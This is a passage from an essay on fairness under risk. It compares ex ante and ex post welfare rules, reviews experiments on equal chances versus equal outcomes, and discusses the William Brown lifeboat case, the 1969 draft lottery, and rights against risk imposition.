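1. In each state, replace the actual distribution with its equally distributed equivalent for everyone. By state dominance, the new prospect is as good as the old one.
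2. Everyone now shares the same fate, so we can rank prospects by the expected utility that everyone has in common.

The resulting rule is the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent. An evaluator can set its degree of inequality aversion anywhere from zero, which gives utilitarianism, to absolute priority for the worst off.

### A gamble that concerns only one person

Ex ante Pareto can also seem compelling when only some people take a risk. Suppose Bob will have 2 units whatever happens, and Ann can take a gamble that affects nobody else. The table compares this prospect with two others, and the last column gives the ex post score, using square roots as before.

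| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Ann gambles | 4.05, 2 | 0.05, 2 | 1.80 |
| Both share a gamble | 2.95, 2.95 | 0.95, 0.95 | 1.95 |

Ann's gamble raises her expected utility from 2 to 2.05 and leaves Bob as he was, so it seems better than no gamble. The shared gamble lowers everyone's expected utility to 1.95, so it seems worse than no gamble, and therefore worse than Ann's gamble. But anyone who cares enough about equality will prefer the shared gamble's result whether the coin lands heads, where e(4.05, 2) is about 2.94, or tails, where e(0.05, 2) is about 0.67. By state dominance, the shared gamble is then at least as good as Ann's, which contradicts the earlier ranking.

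Someone with a weaker aversion to inequality would need different numbers, but Fleurbaey shows that the problem remains. If we accept state dominance, and that a risk shared equally by a group is good when it is good for the group and affects nobody else, we have to rank prospects by a weighted sum of expected utilities. This version of Harsanyi's theorem is more troubling because its Pareto principle is so weak. The earlier objection to ex ante Pareto, that it can approve a policy which is certain to make some people losers, does not apply here because the members of the group win or lose together.

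The ex post rule therefore has to count people who have nothing at stake, most clearly the dead. If we include past generations, how well they lived can affect which risks we should take now, but if we leave them out, our evaluation of the same plan may change as people die.

Fleurbaey replies that comparing ourselves with our ancestors is not so strange. On some ex post rules, including those based on the Gini index, people who will be better off than their ancestors whatever happens can take any risk that is good for them. The past matters only if bad luck could leave them worse off than their ancestors, and he compares the resulting caution to principles of sustainability. He adds that even if a rule counts the inequality created by Ann's gamble as bad, it need not follow that we should stop her, because stopping people from doing what they want may make things worse still. But it is still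 odd that the case for letting Ann gamble should depend on whether someone in ancient Egypt had a good life.

### Caring about a shared fate

Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, derive similar conflicts for individuals who care about fairness to others. Suppose Ann would rather have $8 for herself and $5 for Bob than $7 each. Now suppose the payments depend on a coin toss. On heads, Ann gets $1,000 and Bob gets nothing. Ann must choose the payments for tails before the toss, and she may well choose $7 each, because Bob already has a half chance of getting nothing. This modest concern for fair chances violates independence, which requires her to ignore the payments on heads because they are the same whichever option she chooses. Any theory that ranks Ann's options by the expected value of their outcomes rules out this combination of preferences.

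Their second result concerns equal outcomes. Suppose Ann prefers Together to Coin and doesn't care which side of the coin is called heads. Then if Bob will live on heads, she would rather live on heads than on tails, because she would share his fate. Suppose also that her attitude to her own risks doesn't depend on how they are correlated with Bob's. Then she must still prefer living on heads if Bob will live on tails. But in that case only one of them would survive, so she would prefer Coin to Together, which contradicts the first assumption.

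A person who wants to share others' fate therefore can't judge her own risks without considering other people's. Before she buys insurance, for example, she has to ask what will happen to her neighbours if her house burns down. This complicates her decisions, but it's hardly absurd, since people often care whether a misfortune will strike them alone.

Fudenberg and Levine show that a weighted average of an ex ante and an ex post score can express both concerns. It violates independence and makes attitudes to one's own risks depend on other people's outcomes. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, gives axioms for a rule of this kind. His example is a man who finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl and wonders whether to keep it secretly or toss a coin for it with his brother. The rule is

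V = δ × U(expected payoffs) + (1 − δ) × expected U(actual payoffs),

where U is the man's own payoff minus penalties for envy, when his brother has more, and for guilt, when his brother has less. The weight δ is how much equal chances matter to him relative to equal outcomes.

### Breaking both principles

Gajdos and Maurin argue that a reasonable rule must score a policy strictly between its ex ante and ex post scores whenever the two differ. Their main assumption is that a policy is better if it is at least as good for every person and in every state, and better for some person or in some state. Because this assumption applies only when the comparisons by person and by state agree, someone can accept it without accepting either ex ante Pareto or state dominance.

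We can see how it works by comparing Coin with two riskless policies. If Ann and Bob each get 0.5 for certain, each has the same expected utility as under Coin, but the outcome is better on both heads and tails, since 0.5 is more than e(1, 0). So Coin must score less than 0.5. If they each get 0.25 for certain, the outcome is exactly as good as Coin's on both heads and tails, but each has a worse prospect, so Coin must score more than 0.25. The full theorem also assumes, among other things, that multiplying everyone's income by the same number never changes a ranking.

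The equal mix puts Coin halfway, at 0.375, and this breaks both principles. Suppose a biased coin decides whether Ann and Bob both live or both die, with a 45 per cent chance that they live. The mix gives this prospect 0.45, ranking it above Coin, although each would have a better chance of living in Coin. Now suppose that whoever survives in Coin loses a tenth of a full life. The mix gives this version 0.9 × 0.375 ≈ 0.34 and still ranks it above Named, although its outcome is certain to be worse than Named's.

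Fleurbaey rejects hybrids because they combine the drawbacks of the two approaches. They do, but the problem comes from the ranking rather than the formula. If we record only who lives and who dies, Diamond's preference for Coin over Named already conflicts with state dominance. A clear preference for Together over Coin similarly conflicts with ex ante Pareto, because anyone who has it will accept some reduction in everyone's chances of survival to get a shared fate.

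### Letting outcomes depend on what might have happened

One way out is Broome's, which counts dying after a fair chance as a different outcome from dying without one. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, make this idea explicit. In their main example, the value of ending up in a given state is based on

λ × what the person gets + (1 − λ) × what she could expect to get,

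where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at one half, whoever lives in Coin has ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, and whoever dies has ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 0.25. In Named, Ann still has 1 and Bob has 0. If we now apply the ex post rule with square roots, Named scores 0.25, Coin scores e(0.75, 0.25) ≈ 0.47, and Together scores ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.5.

This gives the order we wanted, and it satisfies state dominance when outcomes are described in the new way. But if we look only at who lives and who dies, the rule will still accept a worse result for the sake of a toss. We also have to assume that Bob is better off if he dies after having had a chance to live than if he dies without one, which people who think a lost chance is worthless will deny. They could instead read the 0.25 as a measure of how fairly we treated him.

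The new descriptions do not solve the problem of people with nothing at stake. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that if such people should never affect the ranking, even when the others all share the same risk, society has to add up a separate score for each person. If we also want to respect people's prospects when everyone shares the same fate, each person's score must depend only on her expected utility. Since her score can't depend on how anyone else fares, this remains true when fates differ, and Coin and Together again rank equally. The rule can still favor equal chances, but it can no longer favor equal outcomes.

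They describe a choice between "three evils": irrationality, which here means breaking principles like state dominance; paternalism, which means overriding people's preferences about their own prospects; and letting unaffected people influence the decision. They call their general results negative. One of their formulas responds to inequality in both chances and outcomes, but it respects people's prospects only for a particular function and a limited range of well-being.

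*Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) suggests two further formulas. The first multiplies the ex post score by a discount for unequal expectations. With square roots, the discount lowers Named from 0.25 to about 0.243 and does not change the other two scores, so a fair chance hardly affects the score. The second gives people with worse prospects more weight when we assess the outcome. If a person's weight is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + her expected utility), Bob counts twice as much as Ann in Named, which lowers its score to about 0.11.

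Bardier and colleagues point out that the formulas also differ about people who end up equally well off. Under the second formula, but not the first, it can be right to take something from the person who had better prospects and give it to the other as compensation for having had worse ones. They say that their fairness principles do not yet narrow the possible rules to simple families.

### Fair in expectation and fair in fact

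The conflict between chances and outcomes is worse for some kinds of risk than for others. In *Fair Division of Lotteries*, Igarashi and Oh (2026) study how to divide goods whose value nobody will know until afterwards. They call a division envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. In their example, Tina, who catches only tuna, and Sam, who catches only salmon, must divide three fishing grounds. Two of the grounds will each yield five tons of each fish. The third is unexplored. It has a 1 per cent chance of holding 1,000 tons of tuna and otherwise holds no tuna. The same odds apply, independently, to salmon.

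| Division | Fair in expectation? | Chance that nobody envies anyone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tina gets both known grounds, Sam the unexplored one | Yes | 0.99% |
| Each gets a known ground, and Sam also gets the unexplored one | No | 99% |

In the first division, Sam and Tina can each expect ten tons. But Sam will probably catch nothing, and if he does find salmon, Tina may still envy him because the same ground might also hold tuna. The chance that Sam has salmon and Tina has nothing to envy is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. In the second division, Tina expects five tons of tuna but could expect 15 from Sam's share, so she envies him at the start. In 99 cases out of 100, however, his extra ground holds no tuna.

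The second division looks better in the final column, but that column shows only whether there is envy, not how much. When Tina envies Sam, she envies him 1,000 tons of tuna. The ex ante test takes that possibility into account, but under the ex post test it counts the same as envy over a single fish.

Igarashi and Oh also find conditions under which the conflict disappears. If the catch in each ground follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting independent events, and both kinds of fish are equally plentiful on average in each ground, then any division that is envy-free in expectation also has the greatest possible chance of being envy-free in fact. That chance may still be low. With two people it is ((1 + p) ÷ 2)², where p is the probability that the two shares turn out to be worth exactly the same to a given person. If such ties are very rare, the chance is only about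 one in four.

The choice of standard also affects what an official can achieve when people may lie. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, consider where to put a facility, such as a clinic, that each person wants nearby. If Ann and Bob live two miles apart, choosing one of their addresses by coin toss gives each an expected journey of one mile, the same as putting the clinic at the midpoint. But after the toss, one of them has to travel two miles.

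The midpoint looks better, but people can pull it towards themselves by giving a false address. For any number of people along a single road, tossing a coin between the two outermost addresses gives nobody a reason to lie and makes the largest expected journey as short as possible. But no method that keeps people honest can guarantee that the longest journey someone actually has to make will average less than 1.5 times the shortest possible. So an official can do as well as if she knew everyone's address if she wants fair expectations, but not if she wants fair outcomes. This advantage largely disappears when locations vary along very many dimensions, because neither standard then allows a guarantee much better than letting one fixed person choose.

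### How much should chances count?

A hybrid rule needs a weight, and the axioms don't determine it. If the ex ante score has weight w, Named and Together keep their scores of 0.25 and 0.5, and Coin gets 0.25 + 0.25w. For each weight, the third column gives the shared chance of living that would be as good as Coin, and the last column gives the share of a full life that the survivor could lose before Coin was no better than Named.

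| Weight on chances | Score for Coin | Shared chance as good as Coin | Loss that cancels the benefit of tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 25% | None |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 27.5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 37.5% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.475 | 47.5% | 47% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

With a lower weight, the survivor loses less from the toss, but we would cut everyone's chances further to avoid an unequal outcome. At a weight of zero, we would accept any shared chance above 25 per cent in place of Coin's 50 per cent, even though about one and a half people would then die on average instead of one. Few people will be happy with either column at a weight of one half. A weaker aversion to inequality would shrink all these numbers, so part of the problem comes from the square root rather than the mixing.

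Saito shows how to infer from someone's choices how much weight she gives to chances relative to outcomes. We ask her which sure change, the same for everyone, would be exactly as good as another person alone gaining $1, and which would be as good as that person alone losing $1. Suppose she answers a loss of $1 each for the gain, because of envy, and a loss of 60 cents each for the loss, because of guilt. We then ask about an even chance of that gain or that loss. If only outcomes matter to her, her answer is the average, a loss of 80 cents. If only chances matter, it is zero, because the other person's expected gain is zero. If she answers a loss of 40 cents, her weight is one half. This is a neat way to measure an attitude, but we can't infer from a person's envy and guilt how an official should treat citizens.

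The weight that a hybrid rule gives to equal chances can decide which policy it favours. Gajdos and Maurin describe a country in which half the workers earn $1,000 a month whatever happens. Without foreign trade, the other half also earn $1,000. With trade, they earn $1,500 if world demand is strong and $600 if it is weak. Suppose strong and weak demand are equally likely, and we use the Gini score, which gives ¾ of the weight to the poorer half. Trade then scores 1,012.5 ex ante and 912.5 ex post, compared with 1,000 for no trade. A hybrid rule therefore favours trade only if it gives the ex ante score more than 87.5 per cent of the weight.

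The weight also probably shouldn't be the same in every case. The workers' chances depend on world demand, which is not a lottery that anyone held in order to be fair. Someone who values fair draws because they keep out favouritism or show equal respect therefore has little reason to give weight to the workers' chances, though she might give weight to Bob's chance in Coin. Someone who thinks that a chance is itself a good will give weight to both. Gajdos and Maurin's theorem allows the weight to vary from case to case, unlike Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula. But if the weight varies, we can't use the rule without a theory of why chances matter, which the rule itself can't provide.

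## What do people choose when equal chances and equal outcomes conflict?

If the axioms don't tell us how much weight to give to equal chances, we might look at how much weight people give them. Economists have often studied such attitudes with the dictator game. One participant, the "dictator", receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. Many dictators give something, and some give half. An even split equalizes both the players' chances and their outcomes, so it doesn't show which kind of equality the dictator cares about. Experimenters have therefore asked people to divide the chances of winning a prize that only one person can get.

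Experiments like these can show what people value and whether their choices are consistent, but not whether their values are correct. If most participants saw no point in tossing a coin between Ann and Bob, Diamond could reply that they were mistaken. The stakes are also usually around $10, so we should be careful about applying the results to policies that may kill people.

### Sharing chances instead of money

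Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, let participants share their chances of winning a prize with a passive second player. Sometimes the two players' draws were independent, and sometimes one player won exactly when the other lost. In the second case, a participant who cares only about outcomes has no reason to share, because one player will win and the other will lose whatever she does, and sharing makes her more likely to lose. A substantial fraction of participants shared anyway. But they shared less than when the draws were independent, so they can't have cared only about equal chances.

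Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, ran a similar experiment with 152 students at the University of Maryland, half of them dictators. Each dictator divided 100 tokens, worth $10 in total, in several tasks, and the experimenters paid out one task chosen at random.

| What the dictator keeps | What the recipient gets | Average given | Gave nothing | Gave half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
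| Money | Money | 21 | 50% | 22% |
| Money | A chance of $10 | 16 | 49% | 12% |
| Money | A chance of $5 | 15 | 39% | 12% |
| A chance of $10 | A chance of $10, and exactly one of them wins | 18 | 57% | 16% |
| A chance of $10 | A chance of $10 in a separate draw | 16 | 54% | 16% |

When exactly one player could win, a dictator who gave the other player no chance of winning was choosing a version of Named with herself as Ann, and one who gave the other player half the chance was choosing Coin. Of the 76 dictators, 33 gave something, and average giving was not significantly lower than in the ordinary game. A concern for outcomes alone can't explain this giving.

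Brock and colleagues argue that a concern for chances alone can't explain the results either. A token was worth ten cents to the recipient on average in every task, so dictators who compare only expected payoffs should have given the same amount each time. But dictators gave less when they kept sure money and the recipient got a gamble. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in a comment on *Dictating the Risk*, consider this weak evidence, partly because it depends on people being neutral towards risk. If a half chance of $10 is worth less than $5 to the recipient, each token does him less good, and a dictator who cares only about people's prospects might reasonably keep more. Freundt and Lange (2017) also note that risk aversion may have a large effect on generosity.

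The two experiments also differ in how dictators responded when only one player could win. In Maryland, they gave slightly more in that case than when the draws were separate, but the difference was not significant. Both experiments fit a hybrid rule of the kind economists have proposed, but neither lets us reliably estimate its weight, because a dictator who keeps her tokens may be selfish rather than indifferent to fair chances.

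### Accepting the result

People may like a fair draw beforehand and still object when they lose. In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) studied games in which one player makes a proposal and the other accepts or rejects it. In one of them, a sequential "battle of the sexes", both players want to reach an agreement but prefer different ones. Participants accepted and rejected a fair lottery in much the same pattern as an even split, although a lottery leaves one player better off than the other. They cared that the lottery was unbiased.

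People can accept a lottery when the alternative is no agreement and still think its result unfair. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) had participants choose between safe and risky options, then allowed redistribution once the results were known. Many participants considered only the opportunities people had had, but most favoured some redistribution. This was true both of people with their own money at stake and of impartial spectators.

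Many of them also distinguished luck from choice. If Ann and Bob take the same gamble and only Ann wins, the difference between them is due to luck. If Bob took a sure sum instead, the difference also reflects their choices. According to the sufficiency claim, equal chances are enough to make a policy fair, so Bob has no complaint if he loses the same gamble that Ann won. Most participants evidently disagreed, even though the gamblers had chosen to take the risk. People exposed to a risk by a government policy usually haven't chosen it, so we might expect even more sympathy for the losers.

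### Revising a fair division

In Machina's story, Benjamin loses a fair toss and asks his mother for another. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) gave 702 people at the University of California, San Diego, versions of the mother's problem. None of them could gain from the draw, so unlike the dictators, they had no selfish reason to favour either side.

Two poor families in Kenya held 20 lottery tickets between them, and the family with the winning ticket would receive a $10 donation. A computer allocated ten of the tickets, and the participant then allocated the other ten. If the computer gave eight tickets to family A and two to family B, a participant who wanted equal chances would give two to A and eight to B, so that each family had ten. In some rounds, she then learned that the winning ticket was one of the ten she had allocated, but not which one, and could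 divide those ten again. If she kept her original division, family B would now have an 80 per cent chance of winning. If she switched to five tickets each, both families would have a 50 per cent chance from then on.

Andreoni and colleagues call the even division "ex post fair", but the outcomes are still unequal, since one family will get $10 and the other nothing. The experiment therefore tests whether people take past chances into account.

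Most people who equalised the families' overall chances did not stick to their division. In one group of 71 people, two-thirds of the first divisions gave the families equal overall chances. When these people unexpectedly got the opportunity to revise, they changed 68 per cent of their divisions, usually to an even split. Across four groups of 239 people in total, the most common pattern was to equalise overall chances first and then switch to an even split, which happened in 44 per cent of cases. People equalised overall chances and kept their division, as Machina's mother does, in only 17 per cent of cases. Practice did not make switching less common.

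Switching makes the overall chances unequal. In the example above, family A wins with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 65 per cent. If the computer had given it all ten tickets, family A's chance would have been 75 per cent, the same as Benjamin's overall chance if he gets a second toss whenever he loses.

The experimenters offered another 72 people a larger donation if they would move all their tickets to whichever family they had treated less generously. These participants refused an extra ten cents 75 per cent of the time, and an extra $5 nearly half the time. One family would win in either case, so an impartial judge who accepts state dominance would take the larger prize. Many participants therefore had something like Diamond's preference, rather than choosing at random between options they liked equally, and they kept to it even though the winning family would receive less.

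We can compare this price with the weights in a hybrid rule. Suppose the computer has given all its tickets to family A and the participant has given all hers to family B. The offer is then a choice between Coin with a $10 prize and Named with a $15 prize. If we treat dollars as units of well-being and take square roots as before, the hybrid rule ranks Coin above Named only if equal chances have more than half the weight.

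### Are people who switch inconsistent?

People may switch because they want equal overall chances at first but stop caring about them once part of the draw is over. Someone who knows this about herself should want to rule out revisions in advance. When we ask her before the draw what to do if one of her tickets wins, she should repeat her original division.

Another explanation is that people follow a simple rule, such as "make things equal between the families whenever you have to choose". Someone who follows this rule will want to stay free to revise her choice, and will ask for an even split in advance if we describe the situation to her. Andreoni and colleagues tested both predictions.

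Seventy-two people who had already had two opportunities to revise decided whether to allow themselves further revisions. They ruled out revisions 41 per cent of the time, kept the option 30 per cent of the time and were otherwise indifferent. Those who had switched to an even split at both earlier opportunities ruled out revisions only 17 per cent of the time and kept the option more than half the time, so the overall figures may not show that many people wanted to stop themselves from switching. People who had never revised ruled out revisions more than 65 per cent of the time, perhaps because they didn't want to enter the same choice twice.

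Another 46 people had to state in advance what should happen if one of their tickets won. Their plans called for an even split in 57 per cent of cases and kept the overall chances equal in 16 per cent. The figures were almost the same, 53 and 15 per cent, for people who were unexpectedly allowed to revise their choices. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is consistent over time and follows a simple rule. One participant wrote about a revision, "I used the same logic as I did before".

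This conclusion about time is reasonable, but the choices are still inconsistent in another way. A participant's division matters only if one of her own tickets wins. Giving two tickets to family A and eight to family B, and planning to switch to five each if one of her tickets wins, therefore has the same effect as giving each family five from the start. Yet in the group of 72, only about one in ten of the early first divisions was even. People gave different answers to the same question, even when they had learned nothing in between. Andreoni and colleagues call the rule "naive" and leave open whether people miss the equivalence or see it and think it doesn't matter.

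Someone who thinks that past chances count can therefore say that most participants overlooked half of the draw. But the same participants apparently used the same rule to make the first divisions, which seem to support equal overall chances. If the rule is too naive to count as evidence against Machina's mother, the first divisions are also weak support for her view.

The results matter for policy even if they don't settle who is right. In Andreoni and colleagues' example, voters may think it fair to offer everyone health insurance at a fair price while they are healthy, but later want insurers to give cheap coverage to people who declined it and then fell ill. If voters expect this, they have less reason to buy insurance early. Similarly, people may agree to run an equal risk and later refuse to accept the result, without feeling that they have changed their minds. A $10 donation is very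 different from a national policy, but a government that asks people only beforehand may overestimate how long their agreement will last.

### Coins and patients

People are much less willing to toss a coin when lives are at stake, as they often are in philosophers' examples. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) asked students about a hospital with one intensive care bed and two people injured in a car crash, a woman of 69 and a man of 32. The man has longer to live, but he caused the crash. Some students judged whether the arguments for saving each patient were equally strong. Others had to choose the woman, the man or a coin toss. Similar experiments used other questions and less serious dilemmas.

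| Decision | Students | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the bed | 119 | 59% | 17% |
| Who gets the bed, asked about fairness | 90 | 76% | 36% |
| Which of two patients gets a kidney | 152 | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 127 | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 159 | 42% | 52% |

When lives were at stake, many students who saw no stronger argument for either patient must still have preferred to pick one. Some may have hoped that a better reason would turn up. In a later version, where the two doctors were firmly deadlocked, 48 per cent chose a coin toss, compared with 23 per cent in the ordinary version.

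The two crash victims also differ in ways that might matter morally, so the example isn't quite Diamond's. Keren and Teigen therefore tried a version with two middle-aged women and no information about who was to blame. Students still gave the coin toss lukewarm ratings at best. Those who saw this version first rated the toss an average of 3.5 out of 10 for fairness and 3.0 for acceptability. Those who had already rated the version with the older woman and the younger man gave it 5.3 and 5.5.

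But the wording mattered a lot. In another experiment, 30 per cent of students would "toss a coin" for the bed, 67 per cent would "use a random device", and 78 per cent would give the two patients "an equal chance". Most students apparently accepted equal chances in principle but disliked the coin, perhaps because it seems too flippant for such a serious decision. Yet when Keren and Teigen told students that the doctors would choose at random and asked them to rank four methods, students preferred the coin and considered it the fairest.

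Students also rated a coin toss for the kidney more highly when the doctor was related to one of the patients (5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.7 otherwise). This fits Stone's view that lotteries are useful because they keep bad reasons out of decisions. If chances were valuable in themselves, it would be less clear why the relationship should matter.

All these patients were imaginary, and the students had nothing to lose. Even so, the results suggest that experiments with small prizes may exaggerate how willing people are to let chance decide serious matters. Keren and Teigen describe a Swiss survey from the 1990s that also suggests this. Researchers asked a large representative sample how the country should decide where to put its nuclear waste, and only 26 per cent found a lottery acceptable. More people accepted negotiation, a decision that needs parliament's approval, and even a decision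 by foreign experts.

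## Does a fair lottery justify a risk that nobody had to run?

The Swiss survey asked where the country should put its nuclear waste. The waste already existed, so some place had to take it, and a lottery would at least have given every suitable place the same chance of avoiding it. Suppose a government instead wants to build a reactor the country doesn't need, and offers to choose the town by lottery. The draw could be just as fair, but people in the losing town could ask why any town should have the reactor.

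The waste is an unavoidable burden, a harm that someone must bear whatever we choose, while the reactor is a created risk, one that exists only because someone chose it over a safer option. The standard examples of fair lotteries, such as the one for a single kidney, involve unavoidable burdens. It isn't obvious that the case for lotteries still holds when the risk could have been avoided.

### Lots in a lifeboat

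On the night of 19 April 1841, the American ship William Brown struck an iceberg 250 miles from Newfoundland. It was carrying 65 passengers and 17 crew, according to *Alexander Holmes Trial*. The Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)* describes what followed. The whole crew and about half the passengers got into two boats, and the other 31 went down with the ship. The larger boat was leaking and overcrowded. About a day later, in heavy rain and a rough sea, its crew began throwing passengers overboard. They killed sixteen passengers but threw out no crew members. A passing ship rescued everyone else the next morning.

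The authorities could find only one of these sailors, Alexander Holmes, in Philadelphia, and tried him for manslaughter. Justice Henry Baldwin's instructions to the jury, reported in *United States v. Holmes*, recommended drawing lots, but only if two other conditions were met first.

Baldwin asked whether anyone had to die, since the danger must leave no alternative except losing one's own life or taking someone else's. He also asked who should draw lots. If two strangers struggle for a plank that can hold only one of them, neither commits a crime. But a sailor may not take the plank from a passenger, because passengers pay to be in the sailors' care. The boat needed enough sailors to handle it, but any sailors beyond that number had no right to save themselves by sacrificing passengers. Baldwin wanted equal chances only for people "in equal relations", and for them he knew of "no mode so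 consonant both to humanity and to justice" as drawing lots.

If sixteen of the 41 people in the boat had to be put overboard, a draw among all of them would have given everyone the same 39 per cent risk. Baldwin would still have thought it unfair, because a passenger might have died while a sailor who wasn't needed survived.

Holmes's lawyers replied that sailors draw lots when they are starving and have time to think, not at midnight in a sinking boat. They also called the crew's method more humane than lots, since it had kept husbands and wives together and spared the women. Baldwin agreed that nobody can hold a draw in a sudden emergency, but said that people who see the disaster coming should hold one while they can. The ship's mate had apparently been thinking of drawing lots that morning, when he parted from the captain. The jury convicted Holmes and recommended mercy, and Baldwin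 sentenced him to six months in prison and a $20 fine.

### Birthdays in a bowl

A government that conscripts soldiers also has to decide who will bear a burden. Before 1969, local boards in the United States had wide discretion over whom to send to Vietnam. Johnson, Dawes and Conley (2019), in *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?*, report that poor men, Black men and high school graduates were more likely than others to be conscripted. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson called for a "Fair And Impartial Random" system. In the message quoted in *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971), he assumed that all the available men were equally qualified and eligible, an assumption much like Baldwin's condition of equal relations.

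On 1 December 1969, officials put 366 capsules in a glass bowl, one for each possible birthday, and people drew them one by one on live television. Men born on 14 September got number 1 and would be called first. The army eventually called men with the first 195 birthdays drawn, according to LibreTexts' *The Vietnam War Draft Lottery*.

As critics suspected, the mixing was poor. Two officials had filled the capsules one month at a time, using a cardboard divider to push each new month into the months already in the box. This mixed the January capsules with others eleven times but the December capsules only once. One of the officials shook the box, but nobody stirred the capsules after pouring them into the bowl, and people mostly drew from the top. With thorough mixing, each month's average draft number should have been close to 183.5.

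| Month | Average draft number | Month | Average draft number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 201.2 | July | 181.5 |
| February | 203.0 | August | 173.5 |
| March | 225.8 | September | 157.3 |
| April | 203.7 | October | 182.5 |
| May | 208.0 | November | 148.7 |
| June | 195.7 | December | 121.5 |

Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, divides the year and the draw into halves. Of the 183 birthdays in the second half of the year, 109 came up in the first half of the draw, compared with 74 of the 183 earlier birthdays. If every order had been equally likely, a gap this large would appear less than once in 2,000 draws. Starr also finds that the draft number fell by an average of 0.226 for each day later in the year, or about 82 places between January and December.

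Officials should have known better after the 1940 draft lottery, when they poured in the capsules in lots of about a hundred and no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. For the next Vietnam lottery they took advice from a committee under the statistician John Tukey, who proposed combining two separate draws so that a fault in either would matter less. He illustrated this with a coin toss in which one party may be cheating. If each party tosses a coin and the result depends on whether the coins match, the chances are equal as long as one coin is fair, even if the other has two heads. Starr finds no sign of bias in the new lottery.

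But even a perfect draw could have settled only which men would go. Whether anyone had to go depended on whether the war was necessary, which Americans bitterly disputed. People who thought it was necessary could see the draft as resembling the lifeboat, while those who didn't could object that the government had created the danger it was now sharing out. Even a supporter of the war could doubt that it needed conscripts, since the United States moved to a volunteer force soon afterwards, as The Saturday Evening Post's *The 1969 Draft Lottery Didn’t Solve Nixon’s Problems* recalls. A man born on 14 September could therefore accept that the draw was fair and still object to being sent.

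### Why anyone?

Suppose we add to the three prospects a fourth, Safe, in which Ann and Bob both live for certain. Broome's argument for lotteries assumes that not everyone can have what they have a claim to. If Safe is available, Ann and Bob both can, so neither needs a chance as a substitute.

Piller explains that Broome's reason for choosing an option like Safe is that claims ought to be satisfied, not that Safe is fairer, because leaving claims equally unsatisfied is also fair. Together may therefore be as fair as Safe, but half the time it kills two people who could have lived.

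If Bob dies in Coin, he might ask "why me rather than Ann?" The official can answer that they had the same chance. Bob might also ask "why anyone?" To answer that, the official has to name something that was worth a death, and the fairness of the toss doesn't provide one. Bob could make this second complaint even if he were the only person at risk, because it doesn't compare him with Ann. It resembles Gertrude's complaint against the debtor who burned the £10.

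If equal exposure justified imposing a risk, an official who had wrongly put Bob at risk could correct the wrong by endangering Ann as well, which would double the expected number of deaths. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, discusses a more extreme case from David McCarthy, in which a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour has a one in 1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one in a million chance. Using the river spreads the risk thinly and equally, but it raises the expected number of victims from 0.001 to 1 and the chance that at least one person is harmed to about 63 per cent.

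In Shirley Jackson's short story *The Lottery*, a village draws lots every year and stones the loser to death. The woman who loses protests that the draw wasn't fair. A fair draw would have removed that objection, but the villagers would still have had no reason to kill anyone.

### If every useful activity creates risk

The obvious reply to "why anyone?" is that everyone imposes avoidable risks on others. Every driver puts strangers at risk, and so, very slightly, does everyone who uses a toaster. If each of us could veto all such risks, ordinary life would have to stop. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two possible solutions. The first is that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. The second is that rights are not absolute, and that anyone who infringes them owes compensation.

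A risk threshold gives a plausible answer for toasters but not for some other cases. Suppose someone puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, and fires at a sleeping man for fun. The chance of killing him is one in 600,000, lower than many risks we put up with, but Smith thinks we could rightly use force to stop it. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that activities such as driving differ because they are valuable to society and a normal part of people's lives. Smith doubts that being customary can justify a risk, and cites Jackson's story. The story is a good objection to the appeal to custom but not to the appeal to social value, since the villagers get nothing worth a life from their lottery.

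Smith's own answer relies on a different idea of risk, in which a harm is a high risk if it would need no special explanation. The sleeping man's death would need none, because the bullet had to be somewhere, but if a neighbour died because someone made toast, we would look for faulty wiring or a gas leak. On this account, drawing lots for a created harm puts everyone in the draw at high risk, however many tickets there are, because no special explanation is needed for any particular ticket losing. But Frick's randomly fatal vaccine seems to put every child at high risk in the same way, and each child has good reason to want it. Smith's idea may identify which risks need a justification, but we still have to decide what would justify them.

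In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) argues that people may impose a kind of risk if a general ban on it would restrict their freedom too much. If generally permitting the risk would do too much damage to other people's well-being, anyone who imposes it needs a sufficient reason. This view allows the risks of ordinary life but leaves Bob's question open for serious risks.

### Hansson's criterion

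The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a fuller answer in 2003. He starts with a right not to be exposed to risk by other people and asks when that right is overridden. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) reaches his criterion by correcting a series of simpler ones.

| We may expose a person to a risk only if… | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| the benefits to anyone outweigh it | We could endanger one person for another's profit |
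| the benefits to her outweigh it | She could stop all traffic, since strangers' driving does nothing for her |
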